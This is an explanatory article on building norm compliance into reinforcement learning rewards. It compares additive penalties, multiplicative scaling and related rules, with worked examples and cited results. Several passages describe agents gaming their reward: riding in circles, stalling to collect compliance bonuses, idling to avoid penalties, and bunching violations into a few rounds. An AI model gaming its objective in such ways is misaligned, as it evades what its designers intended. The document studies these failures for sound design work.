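# Adding or multiplying: how to build norm compliance into a reinforcement learning agent's reward

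## Norms, rewards and five ways to combine them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that earn more. A program trained this way beat the world champion at Go, and engineers use the method to train robots, driving systems and language models. In most of these settings, people want more than a finished task. A delivery vehicle should arrive, but it should also obey traffic law and keep clear of pedestrians. Training gives the agent no incentive to comply with such norms unless compliance affects what it optimises.

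A designer can arrange that in five ways. Two change the reward, either by subtracting a penalty for each breach or by multiplying the reward by a factor that shrinks with each breach. The other three leave the reward as it is and instead cap the number of breaches, block the forbidden actions outright, or rank the rules above the task. With the same task and rule, an agent can behave quite differently depending on the method.

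### Reinforcement learning in brief

Researchers usually describe the agent's environment as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of reaching each next state after a given action, and a reward for each state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

A policy, written π, picks an action in every state. The measure of a policy is its return, the sum of the rewards it brings in, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

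G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Because the return depends partly on chance, the agent maximises the expected return. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An agent that has the Q-values of the best policy only needs to pick the highest-valued action in each state. In Q-learning, a common method in research on norms, the agent starts with rough values. After every step, it moves Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. This update is based on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows.

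Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, points out that a trained agent amounts to a function from states to actions, which relies on another function that predicts future reward. Neither function records reasons, so an observer may be able to tell which actions were punished, but not which rule the punishment enforced.

Many tasks come in episodes, such as one game or one delivery round. The task return, T, is the total task reward the agent collects over an episode, without any adjustment for norms. The violation count, V, is the number of norm violations in the episode.

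### What a norm is

A norm is a rule about how an agent ought to behave, which the agent is able to break. For example, a robot can drive through a zone that someone has marked as off-limits, but not through a wall. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a community whose hidden norms a newcomer has to work out. Walls stop the newcomer, but a forbidden move goes ahead, and a red cross then marks the offender for one time step. Some of the 50 norms put a marked zone out of bounds; others prescribe the shape of a queue or the order in which people may claim seats. In every test episode, an agent that ignores the norm and takes the shortest path will break it.

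Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with such rules, which include obligations, prohibitions and permissions. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something. Many norms are conditional ("lock the door when it is night"), and a permission often works as an exception to a wider rule. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan say these features are why norms need different treatment from the ordinary constraints of safety engineering. A norm describes ideal behaviour, which actual behaviour may fail to match, and other norms can activate or override it.

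*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) distinguishes failing to comply with a norm from violating it. An ambulance driver who runs a red light on an emergency call has not complied with the rule about red lights, but has not violated it if the law makes an exception for emergencies. On this usage, V should include only non-compliance that no exception covers.

Norms can also conflict. Some conflict directly, as when speeding is forbidden but a parent with a dying child in the car ought to speed. In other cases, two duties cannot both be met. Neufeld's example is someone who must be at work and at their mother's birthday party at the same time. In the worst case, which Neufeld calls normative deadlock, every available action violates a norm. Ranking the norms can settle some of these conflicts, but an objective that assumes perfect compliance is always possible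 gives no guidance in a deadlock.

Some norms, called contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only once another norm has been violated. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet is not full, ought to place an order. Logicians have argued for decades over a similar case, in which you ought not to murder, but if you do, you ought to do it gently. Neufeld separates two readings of such obligations. In a compensatory case, the second act makes up for the original violation, as in many legal arrangements. In a sub-ideal case, it only makes a bad situation less bad, because the agent has violated one obligation instead of two. The reading a reward designer chooses determines whether placing the order should cancel the penalty for not keeping the cabinet full or only avoid a second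 penalty.

### From norm to norm signal

A reward-driven agent needs a norm signal, a measurement of whether a norm was complied with or violated, because it cannot learn from a norm stated in words. For a simple norm, a hand-written rule is enough. The designer attaches labels to each state, such as "in zone" and "people present", and the rule reports a violation whenever both labels hold.

Even here, someone has to connect what sensors detect with what the norm is about. Sensors can detect a person leaving a shop with an unpaid item, but theft is a legal category. Alcaraz links the two with "counts-as" rules, under which taking the item counts as stealing unless the person is the shop's manager.

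Other norms depend on history. Some in NormGym require the agent to visit a designated zone before sitting down, and a snapshot of a seated agent does not show whether it made the visit. The usual remedy is an automaton, which has a few internal states and moves between them as events occur, so that its current state records the relevant past. A reward machine is an automaton that also issues rewards. In the version that *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes, an accepting state marks success and a rejecting state marks unrecoverable failure. Once the agent's state includes the machine's state, the Markov assumption holds again and standard algorithms apply. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) uses reward machines to express the rules of highway driving.

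Neufeld and colleagues build automata from descriptions of violations in temporal logic. After each violation, the automaton returns to an earlier state. Without a reset like this, an agent that had broken a norm once could keep breaking it without adding to V.

When nobody can write a rule down precisely, a learned classifier can take its place. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) used models with some commonsense moral knowledge as an "artificial conscience" for agents in 25 text adventure games. The agents behaved more morally without performing worse.

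More recent work often uses a language model to judge compliance. The judge model in *AdaGuard* (2026) returns a verdict of compliance or violation for each written policy. *Grad2Reward* (2026) sets out the simplest way to turn a verdict into reward. The designer gives each criterion a weight w, and the answer receives w if the judge finds the criterion satisfied and nothing otherwise. Judges can also give grades. In *HIPO*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) have a language model score from 0 to 1 how well an answer follows the operator's standing instructions and, in a separate query, how well it serves the user. They use separate queries because a judge that assesses both at once tends to let one assessment influence the other. Separate scores also let the designer choose how to combine them, which is hard to do once they have been blended into one.

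### The five combination rules

A combination rule joins the task return and the norm signal into what the agent optimises. In the table, E[·] is the average over episodes.

| Combination rule | What the agent optimises | What the designer sets |
|---|---|---|
| Additive penalty | maximise E[T − λV] | penalty weight λ, the amount subtracted for one violation |
| Multiplicative scaling | maximise E[T × c^V] | compliance factor c, between 0 and 1 |
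| Constraint | maximise E[T] subject to E[V] ≤ d | budget d, the highest average number of violations allowed |
| Shield | maximise E[T] using only the actions that the shield lets through | which actions the shield blocks or replaces |
| Lexicographic objective | minimise E[V]; among the policies that reach the minimum, maximise E[T] | the ranking, and perhaps some slack |

A compliance factor that can only be 0 or 1 is a gate, meaning that one condition decides whether the agent receives any reward. Slack is the amount by which a higher-ranked goal may fall short of its best value while the agent considers lower-ranked goals.

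One project can use more than one rule. In NormGym, the newcomer's reward is a sum, the task reward minus λ for each sanction. The benchmark's headline score is a gate, because an episode counts as a joint success only if the agent finishes the whole task with no violations. The best language model that Li and colleagues tested achieved this in 55.3% of episodes. An agent could therefore earn a fairly high reward, with good task results and a few sanctions, but score zero on joint success.

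A useful way to compare the rules is to ask what a violation costs the agent. The price of a violation is the extra task return that would just make one more violation worthwhile. If F(T, V) is the quantity the agent maximises, the price p solves

F(T + p, V + 1) = F(T, V).

An agent will commit a further violation if doing so gains it more than p in task return, and will refrain if the gain is smaller. This threshold may be constant, or it may depend on the agent's task return so far and its number of past violations. Under some rules no finite p solves the equation, so no amount of task return would lead the agent to commit the violation.

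Whether an agent should be allowed to trade norm compliance for other rewards is disputed. Alcaraz accepts trade-offs between task performance and moral values in machine ethics, where compromise is normal, but objects to them for norms, arguing that compliance is an obligation and not a negotiable preference. The objection applies most clearly to weighted sums. It is weaker where the norm itself lets an agent do something as long as it compensates for it, as a compensatory duty arguably does.

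### Per step or per episode

The formulas in the table don't specify when to combine the signals. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three options. The designer can combine the signals at every step and add up the results, combine the totals of each episode and then average over episodes, or average the totals first and then combine the averages.

A weighted sum gives the same total whether the penalty is subtracted at each step or at the end of the episode. Suppose a job has two steps worth 5 points each, and the agent violates a norm during the second. With λ = 2, step-by-step subtraction gives 5 + (5 − 2) = 8, and subtraction at the end gives 10 − 2 = 8. With multiplication and c = 0.5, the step-by-step result is 5 + 2.5 = 7.5, but the whole-episode result is 10 × 0.5 = 5.

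The result of scaling also depends on whether it is done before or after averaging. Suppose a policy always earns 10 and commits two violations in half of its episodes and none in the rest. Scaling each episode and then averaging gives (10 + 2.5) / 2 = 6.25. Averaging first gives T = 10 and V = 1, which scales to 5. With the additive penalty, the result is 8 in either order.

Step-by-step multiplication has a further weakness when rewards are sparse. If a robot earns its reward only on handing over a parcel, the reward is zero on the step where it breaks the norm, so halving that reward does not penalize the violation. The form T × c^V avoids this because it applies the factor to the reward for the whole episode.

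The right timing depends on the harm. Mertens and colleagues illustrate the step-by-step form with a car that hits an obstacle. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of a single impact, so many light bumps are not equivalent to one crash. A patient who undergoes a treatment once cares about how that one course turns out, which calls for combining by episode. A company that processes thousands of videos a day can reasonably look at averages. The constraint and the lexicographic objective, as the table defines them, both work on averages, so a policy can satisfy a budget of one violation per episode by committing two in every second episode and none in the rest. A shield acts at each step, before the agent moves.

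Combining by episode creates a technical problem. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that a non-linear rule cannot be split into an immediate part and a future part, which invalidates the Bellman equation and the many standard algorithms that rely on it. The solution is similar to the one for norms about the past, in that the agent's state has to include what it has accumulated so far.

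Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a more general limit. A single ordinary reward, one number for each state and action, can reproduce a ranking of policies on several objectives only if the ranking uses a weighted sum of those objectives. It cannot reproduce constraints or lexicographic rankings, except in degenerate cases such as a constraint that every policy already meets. The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies. If the designer cares only about which policy is best, any fixed, deterministic policy can be made optimal by some ordinary reward, so a well-chosen penalty can imitate a stricter rule at the optimum. Skalse and Abate prefer to require a match on the full ranking because training in a complex environment seldom reaches the optimum, and the agent's behaviour then depends on how the reward ranks the suboptimal policies.

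### The courier example

A small example makes it possible to compare the rules with numbers. A robot delivers parcels in a building and must not cross a marked zone while people are in it. The norm is conditional, and the norm signal is a simple rule that adds one to V each time the robot crosses the zone with people inside. An episode is one delivery round, without discounting. The robot has four possible policies, each of which gives the same result in every episode:

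| Policy | What the robot does | Task return T | Violations V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stays put | 0 | 0 |
| B | takes the long way round | 6 | 0 |
| C | crosses the zone once | 9 | 1 |
| D | takes every shortcut | 12 | 4 |

The robot complies equally well under policies A and B, but delivers parcels only under B. Under C, it scores 3 more points than under B, with one more violation. Under D, it scores another 3 points but commits three more violations than under C, so each extra violation adds only 1 point.

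## Additive penalties: a fixed price for each violation

An additive penalty, T − λV, is the simplest way to give an agent a reason to comply. Each violation lowers the reward by λ, however much the agent has earned and however many violations it has already committed.

In the courier example, the robot's choice depends on λ as follows:

| Policy | T − λV | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
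| A (stays put) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (long way round) | 6 | 6 | 6 | **6** |
| C (crosses once) | 9 − λ | 8.5 | **7** | 4 |
| D (every shortcut) | 12 − 4λ | **10** | 4 | −8 |

D is best only while λ is below 1, because each of its extra violations gains 1 point. Between 1 and 3 the robot follows C, because the 3 points it gains from a single crossing exceed the penalty. Above 3 it follows B, the long way round. Policy A is never best, since B also has no violations and earns more.

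### The same penalty at higher stakes

If the parcels become ten times as valuable and nothing else changes, the task returns become 0, 60, 90 and 120, and the thresholds rise to 10 and 30. Before the change, λ = 5 secured full compliance, and the robot took the long way round. With the same λ, it now scores 60 under B, 85 under C and 100 under D, so it chooses D, the policy with the most violations, taking every shortcut and crossing the occupied zone four times a round.

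Whether that is a fault depends on the norm. If a crossing does a fixed amount of harm, and λ measures that harm in the same units as the delivery reward, a robot that crosses for a valuable enough parcel is doing what the designer intended. Economists think about pollution taxes similarly. If people are entitled to a clear zone whatever the parcels are worth, no λ represents the norm, although a large enough λ will produce the right behaviour at any stakes the designer foresaw. The shift can also happen by accident, for example if an engineer rescales the task reward to make training more stable and forgets to rescale λ.

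Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) report results consistent with this in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*. They trained agents in Craftax, an open-ended survival game, under a norm against killing harmless creatures such as cows. An agent can grow its food instead, but killing is easier, and a kill adds about 2.5 points to its return. Agents with no penalty killed in 95% of episodes. With a 1-point penalty, less than the gain from a kill, they still killed in 76%. With a 10-point penalty, they killed in 1%, and their average return fell from 37.1 to 31.8. The 1-point penalty deterred some killing, presumably because a kill is worth more in some situations than in others.

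### A weighted sum of two objectives

In research on agents with several objectives, T − λV is a linear scalarisation, meaning that it combines the objectives into one number by taking a weighted sum. The weights are 1 on task return and λ on avoiding violations. A weighted sum works with standard algorithms, but it limits which policies the designer can obtain.

We can see the limit by plotting each policy as a point, with violations on the horizontal axis and task return on the vertical. For a given λ, policies of equal value lie on a line with slope λ, and the agent picks the policy on the highest such line. That policy always lies on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points.

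A fifth courier policy, E, has a task return of 9.5 and two violations. It delivers more than C and commits fewer violations than D, so it's a reasonable compromise, but its point lies just below the straight line from C to D. E beats C only if λ is below 0.5 and beats D only if λ is above 1.25, so no penalty weight selects it.

If only averages matter, the designer loses nothing by using an additive penalty. A robot that follows C in two rounds out of three and D in the third averages 10 points and two violations per round, which is better than E. But a designer who allows at most two violations in any one round can't use that mixture, because D always exceeds the limit. E is then the best policy available, and no additive penalty will lead the robot to choose it. Singh and colleagues regard ethical violations as this kind of case, because good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in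 another.

### The smallest weight that secures compliance

For the courier, finding a sufficient λ is easy. For each policy that violates the norm, λ must exceed the extra task return over B, the best compliant policy, divided by the extra violations. This ratio is 3/1 = 3 for C and 6/4 = 1.5 for D, so λ has to exceed 3. A realistic environment has far too many policies to check each one this way.

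In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021) turn the comparison into an algorithm with a guarantee. Their agent has a reward for its own task, a negative reward for violating norms and a positive reward for praiseworthy acts. They define an ethical policy as one that maximizes both ethical rewards, so an agent can't compensate for violations with praiseworthy acts. An ethical-optimal policy is an ethical policy with the highest task return.

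If an ethical policy exists, some finite weight w on the ethical rewards provably makes every optimal policy ethical-optimal. Raising w eventually makes any given unethical policy worse than an ethical one. A finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, so the largest weight needed for any unethical policy is enough for all of them.

To find the weight w, the algorithm computes the part of the convex hull containing the policies that are best for some positive w. It picks out the ethical-optimal policies among these, then finds the w above which they beat the rest in every state by solving inequalities in which w is the only unknown.

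Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate this with the Public Civility Game, a small grid in which garbage blocks an agent's path. The agent loses 10 points on the norm reward if it throws the garbage at another agent and gains 10 on the praise reward if it pushes the garbage into a bin. Three policies matter, with these discounted values from the starting state:

| Policy | Task | Norm violations | Praiseworthy acts | Best when |
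|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | w < 0.24 |
| Avoids hitting the other agent | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 < w < 0.7 |
| Puts the garbage in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | w > 0.7 |

The first threshold, where 4.67 − 10w equals 2.27, is a weight of 0.24, or a penalty of 2.4 points. Above it, the agent stops violating the norm. The second threshold, where 2.27 equals 0.59 + 2.4w, is a weight of 0.7, nearly three times as high. Above that, the agent should use the bin, and an agent trained by Q-learning did.

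The guarantee assumes that an ethical policy exists, that the environment is finite, and that the designer already has ethical rewards that measure the right things. An ethical policy always exists if the rewards simply count violations, since some policy achieves the minimum, but one may not exist when ethical aims compete, as when the praiseworthy act would itself violate a norm. Finding the hull by value iteration requires a model of the environment, including its transition probabilities, and takes considerably more computation than solving a single-objective problem.

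The weight is also specific to the environment. If the parcels become ten times as valuable, the smallest sufficient weight becomes ten times as large, and the designer has to recompute it. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) uses linear programming to extend the approach to several ordered values. Other methods adjust λ during training until violations fall to a set limit.

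### Punishments of any size

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes norm-guided reinforcement learning, a method that is effective "regardless of the magnitude of the punishment". This appears to contradict the courier example, where the size of the penalty determines the outcome.

In Neufeld's method, a theorem prover checks every action against a set of norms, including any exceptions and "counts-as" rules. The agent receives a fixed punishment p, such as −1, if the prover can prove that the action is forbidden in the current state, and 0 otherwise. The agent learns one Q-function to predict task reward and another to predict punishment, instead of adding p to its task reward.

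Changing p from −1 to −10 multiplies every policy's expected punishment by ten. The policy with the least punishment stays the same, so the set of ethical policies does not depend on p. That is Neufeld's theorem, and it leaves open how the agent weighs punishment against the task. The paper gives two ways to do that:

- The agent can add the Q-values together, with a weight w on the punishment. The price of a violation is then w times the size of p, which is λ under another name. With p = −1 the courier needs a w above 3, and with p = −10 it needs a w above 0.3.
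- The agent can first narrow its choice to the actions with the least expected punishment and use the task values only to choose among those. This is a lexicographic objective, and since the agent never trades one quantity for the other, their relative size is irrelevant.

In an ordinary sum with a fixed weight, the size of the penalty matters. It becomes irrelevant only when the designer sets the trade-off between task reward and compliance in some other way, or doesn't allow the agent to make that trade-off at all.

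Neufeld tested both versions on a small Pac-Man game in which eating the ghost earned 200 points but violated a duty of benevolence. An ordinary Q-learning agent ate an average of 0.85 ghosts per game and won 68.5% of games. Both norm-guided versions ate 0.14 and won 82%. The theorem describes optimal policies, which these agents evidently had not learned. When Neufeld added a supervisor that filtered out forbidden actions during play, the average fell to 0.001 ghosts per game.

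The method does not handle contrary-to-duty obligations. Once the agent has failed in its primary duty, the prover classes all remaining actions as forbidden. The agent receives the same penalty p for each, so it has no incentive to choose the action the secondary obligation requires.

In a larger maze with two ghosts, the agent had to estimate its Q-values from a few features of the game instead of storing one for every state. The weighted version worked well, and Pac-Man ate fewer than 0.02 ghosts of each colour per game, down from more than 0.8. Under the lexicographic version, Pac-Man stayed at its starting position, where it could not violate any norms.

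### Penalties that stop the agent working

In the courier example, no λ makes standing still (policy A) optimal, but only because policy B, the long way round, never violates the norm. Suppose the robot takes a wrong turn on that route and crosses the zone in one round out of ten. B is then worth 6 − 0.1λ, and standing still becomes the best policy once λ exceeds 60, so a useful penalty now has an upper limit as well as a lower one. The formal definition of an ethical policy does not rule out standing still, because a robot that never moves has the fewest violations.

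During training, almost every policy carries some risk of this kind because the agent explores by taking random actions. The agent may learn that moving leads to penalties long before it finds a compliant route.

This seems to have happened when Li and colleagues trained a separate conventional deep reinforcement learning agent for each norm in NormGym. An agent earned 10 points for each of its two goals and lost 0.1 per step, 5 per collision and 20 per violation. Without the collision and violation penalties, the simpler of two network designs had 100% task success on a familiar layout. With them, task success fell to 10.7%, while joint success, which requires finishing the task with no violations, only rose from 6.7% to 8.0%. The penalised agents chose to wait on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they waited on every step.

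Li and colleagues removed both penalties together, so the result doesn't show how much of the damage the norm penalty did alone. It does show that a large penalty is no substitute for knowing how to comply. The penalised agents had no joint successes on norms about procedures and queues.

Earlier experiments in SafeLife, a set of grid-world tasks, showed a similar pattern, although the penalty was for side effects, such as wrecking patterns of living cells, rather than for violations of a stated norm. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained with a range of values of λ. When the task was to remove certain patterns, small values of λ made little difference. Above about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and side effects then fell to near zero because the agent had stopped attempting the task. No intermediate value gave both good performance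 and few side effects.

Agents did worse on the other SafeLife tasks. When they had to create patterns, every agent in the sweep scored lower on a combined measure of reward, speed and side effects than an agent that did nothing. When they had to find an exit, higher penalties reduced the damage, but the agents did not reliably learn to walk through robust patterns instead of fragile ones at any value of λ.

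### Shaping rewards and what they cannot do

Reward shaping, which adds small rewards to guide learning, is a common remedy for an agent that makes no progress. Li and colleagues gave their agents 6 points for each step towards a goal and subtracted 6 for each step away. Task success rose from 10.7% to 39.0% with one network and from 16.0% to 54.7% with the other. Joint success hardly changed with the first network and fell from 12.7% to 7.3% with the second.

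Shaping can also change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, analyse well-known "bugs" of this kind. In one, a learner received a reward whenever it rode a simulated bicycle towards a goal but lost nothing for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. They also worked out which additions are safe. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

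F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode, each intermediate potential enters the discounted sum twice, with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and a minus sign when it leaves, and the two cancel. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy that starts there gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

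Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, potential-based terms are the only changes that are safe in every environment. Any other addition can make a worse policy optimal in some environments, and the designer would need to know more about the environment to rule this out.

Potential-based shaping never changes the optimal policy, so it cannot make an agent follow a norm that the best policy for the task violates. Suppose the courier's designer gives the occupied zone a potential of −5, with no discounting. The robot loses 5 points on entering the zone and gets them back on leaving, so it still takes every shortcut. If the potential is instead −5 times the number of violations so far, the robot gets the points back when the episode ends, because the potential must then return to zero. An additive penalty deters violations because the agent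 never gets the points back.

The two kinds of term can work together. A potential that rises along the longer route could help a robot find that route sooner, while the penalty gives the robot a reason to prefer it.

### Why a bonus for compliance is different

Instead of punishing violations, a designer might reward compliance. Suppose the agent receives a bonus r on every step on which it does not violate the norm. Without discounting, an episode of n steps with V violations then adds

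r(n − V) = rn − rV.

The term −rV is an additive penalty with λ = r. The term rn rewards the agent for each step the episode lasts. If all episodes have the same length, rn is a constant, so the bonus and the penalty produce the same behaviour. But if the agent can affect the length, the bonus gives it an incentive to prolong the episode.

A designer can introduce this incentive without noticing, because a conditional norm is satisfied whenever its condition is false. "If people are in the zone, do not cross it" holds on every step when the zone is empty. A robot that earns a bonus whenever the rule holds therefore earns it most of the time, whatever it does.

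The restraining bolt has this problem. De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the technique in 2019 and named it after the *Star Wars* device that keeps droids obedient. The designer writes each rule in temporal logic and attaches a reward to it. An automaton tracks events and checks whether the rule is satisfied, and the agent collects the reward on each step when it is. For a conditional rule, that includes every step when the condition does not hold.

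Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, work through an example with a travelling merchant. The merchant earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each resource it unloads at the market. A norm forbids taking wood from trees, and the bolt pays r on each step on which the merchant does not break it. The merchant starts in a dangerous area, where it can fight its way out or make up to 15 futile attempts to escape, after which it loses 50 points. With γ = 0.9, two conditions have to hold for it to collect ore, leave the wood alone and finish the trip:

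- To make leaving the wood worthwhile, r must exceed 103.1. The wood brings 50 points at once and 100 at the market six steps later, which discounting reduces to 53.1.
- To make leaving the dangerous area worthwhile, r must be below 60.0. The trip to the market lasts 10 steps and stalling lasts 15, so a merchant that stalls collects five more bonuses.

No bonus meets both conditions. When r is below about 74, the merchant takes the wood, and when r is higher, it stays where it is. Neufeld and Ciabattoni call this procrastination in Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) and write that it can occur "no matter which rewards we choose".

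The result depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.8, the same two conditions allow any bonus between about 76 and 123. Neufeld and colleagues argue, however, that the designer may already have tuned γ for the main task and be unable to change it.

Another possible repair is to give the bonus only when the norm's condition holds and the agent complies. But then the courier would have a reason to seek out occupied zones and get the bonus for not crossing them.

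### Normative restraining bolts

Neufeld and colleagues reverse the technique with a normative restraining bolt, which describes what counts as a violation and subtracts r when one occurs. It adds no reward or punishment on steps where the norm does not apply. The idea follows the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as a rule whose violation necessarily brings a sanction.

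The penalty must still exceed 103.1 for the merchant to leave the wood alone. But stalling now earns nothing and ends with a loss of 50, so the penalty has no upper limit.

Penalties can also make episodes too short. If continuing the task leads to unavoidable violations, the agent saves points by ending the episode early. This doesn't happen in the merchant example because there is a compliant route to the market.

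Neufeld and colleagues tested the normative bolt on a larger map and trained the merchant for 5,000 episodes under each set of norms. Without norms, the merchant took the route with the most resources and fought whenever bandits attacked.

The "pacifist" norms contain a contrary-to-duty obligation. The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, but if it is attacked in one, it must hand over its goods instead of fighting. The penalty is 5 points for entering a dangerous area and another 120 for failing to hand over the goods. The map forced the merchant through one dangerous area, where it gave up its goods as the norm required. It then avoided a second area, although the route through it offered more resources. The attack that follows entry seems to be a stronger deterrent than the 5-point penalty, because the merchant then loses either its goods or 120 points.

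Separate penalties make this possible. If the designer joins both obligations into one formula, violating the first makes the whole formula false, and the merchant gains nothing by meeting the second. With a penalty for each, the merchant can still avoid the second penalty after incurring the first. The first penalty still applies even if the merchant meets the second obligation, which matches the sub-ideal reading of such obligations.

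To allow an exception, the designer adds a reward that cancels the penalty. In the "environmentally friendly" case, extracting wood carries a 100-point penalty, but a merchant that has no wood yet also receives a 100-point reward. The merchant can't use this reward to gain points overall, because every situation that triggers it also triggers the penalty. The merchant took wood exactly once. In another case, it faced a 50-point penalty for failing to reach the market by sunset and chose a shorter, less profitable route.

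Neufeld and colleagues set all these penalties by trial and error, which becomes harder as norms become more numerous and start to conflict. Any change to the norms also requires retraining the agent. In a later version of the method, they derive the penalties from a ranking of the norms.

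## Multiplicative scaling: a price that rises with what is at stake

A penalty of 5 points kept the courier out of the occupied zone only until the parcels became more valuable. Multiplicative scaling avoids this problem by deducting a share of the return instead of a fixed amount. The agent maximises T × c^V, where T is the return before any deduction, c is the compliance factor and V is the number of violations. If c is 0.5, the first violation halves the return and the second halves it again.

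The four courier policies now score as follows:

| Policy | T × c^V | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 | c = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (stays put) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (long way round) | 6 | **6** | 6 | 6 |
| C (crosses once) | 9c | 4.5 | **7.2** | 8.55 |
| D (every shortcut) | 12c⁴ | 0.75 | 4.92 | **9.77** |

B beats C when 9c is less than 6, so the robot takes the long way round if c is below 2/3. C beats D when 12c⁴ is less than 9c, which means c³ is below 3/4 and c is below about 0.91. Between 2/3 and 0.91 the robot crosses once, and above 0.91 it takes every shortcut.

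If the parcels become ten times as valuable, every score in the table becomes ten times as large. The ranking and both thresholds stay the same, so an engineer can rescale the task reward without changing c.

### A price in proportion to the return

The price of a violation is the p that solves (T + p) × c^(V+1) = T × c^V. Dividing both sides by c^V gives

p = T(1/c − 1).

With c = 0.5, the agent commits a violation only if it gains more than T, which would more than double its return. With c = 0.8, it needs to gain only more than a quarter of T. A courier robot on policy B earns 6 points, so a first crossing must add more than 6 points at c = 0.5 or 1.5 points at c = 0.8. The crossing adds 3, so the robot refuses at c = 0.5 and crosses at c = 0.8. With the more valuable parcels, the crossing adds 30 and the thresholds are 60 and 15, so the choices are the same.

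A multiplicative penalty shrinks when less is at stake. On a round worth 0.6 points, a robot with c = 0.5 will cross for any gain above 0.6, even though the people in the zone are no less exposed than on other rounds. An additive penalty is the same size whatever the round is worth.

Multiplication has one clear advantage over a large penalty when the robot follows B imperfectly, taking a wrong turn on the long way round and crossing the zone in one round out of ten. In that case, a penalty above 60 made standing still the best policy. Under multiplication, B is worth 6 × (0.9 + 0.1c), which is above zero for every compliance factor c. Standing still scores zero, so it is never the best policy.

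### Taking logarithms

For positive returns, a logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log(T × c^V) = log T − V × log(1/c).

The logarithm preserves order, so the policy with the highest product also has the highest sum of logarithms. Multiplying the task return by c is therefore equivalent to subtracting a penalty of log(1/c) from its logarithm. For c = 0.5, that penalty is about 0.69.

Multiplication therefore misses nearly the same policies as addition. The fifth courier policy, E, earned 9.5 points with two violations. Under addition, no penalty weight made E the best choice because it lay below the straight line from C to D, which passes through 10 points at two violations. On a logarithmic scale, the corresponding line passes through about 9.91 points, so E can't be the best choice under multiplication either. Multiplication offers only a small gain, since it could favor a policy that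 earned 9.95 points with two violations and addition could not.

The equivalence no longer holds when results vary by chance. The agent then maximises the average of the product, and the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. Suppose people occupy the zone in only half the rounds, and the robot can't tell in advance which. Policy D earns 12 points every time, with four violations in half the rounds and none in the others. With c = 0.3, its average is (12 + 0.1)/2, or about 6.05, so the agent chooses it over B at 6 and C at 5.85. An agent that maximised the average of the logarithmic sum would choose B, valued at log 6, over C at about log 4.9 and D at about log 1.1.

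The difference arises because a round with several violations already earns almost no reward, so further violations in it take away little. An agent maximising the average product therefore does better by concentrating its violations in a few rounds than by spreading them out. The designer has no reason to want this concentration if each violation does the same harm.

*An exact solution in Markov decision process with multiplicative rewards* (2020) studies a related case, in which rewards multiply from step to step. It proves that a multiplicative reward, scaled down far enough, can approximate the best policy under any additive reward as closely as one likes. The reverse does not hold in general, so a designer who wants to maximise the expected product can't count on finding an additive reward that gives the same behaviour.

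### Negative returns reverse the incentive

Many task rewards subtract points for time or energy, which can push the return below zero. Suppose these deductions lower every courier policy's return by 20 points, to −20, −14, −11 and −8. With c = 0.5, the scores are −20, −14, −5.5 and −0.5. Policy D scores highest because each violation halves the loss. At a return of −14, the price formula gives −14, meaning that the robot would give up as much as 14 points of task return to commit a violation. An additive penalty would still rank the policies as before, because subtracting 20 from every return leaves the differences between them unchanged.

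This problem has arisen in robotics, where *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method called Constraints as Terminations. Despite its name, the method scales rewards. At each step, it computes a number δ between 0 and 1 that grows with the severity of the worst violation, then multiplies that step's reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ. Chane-Sane and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative, and regard this as harmless because a designer can shift any reward that has a lower limit upward.

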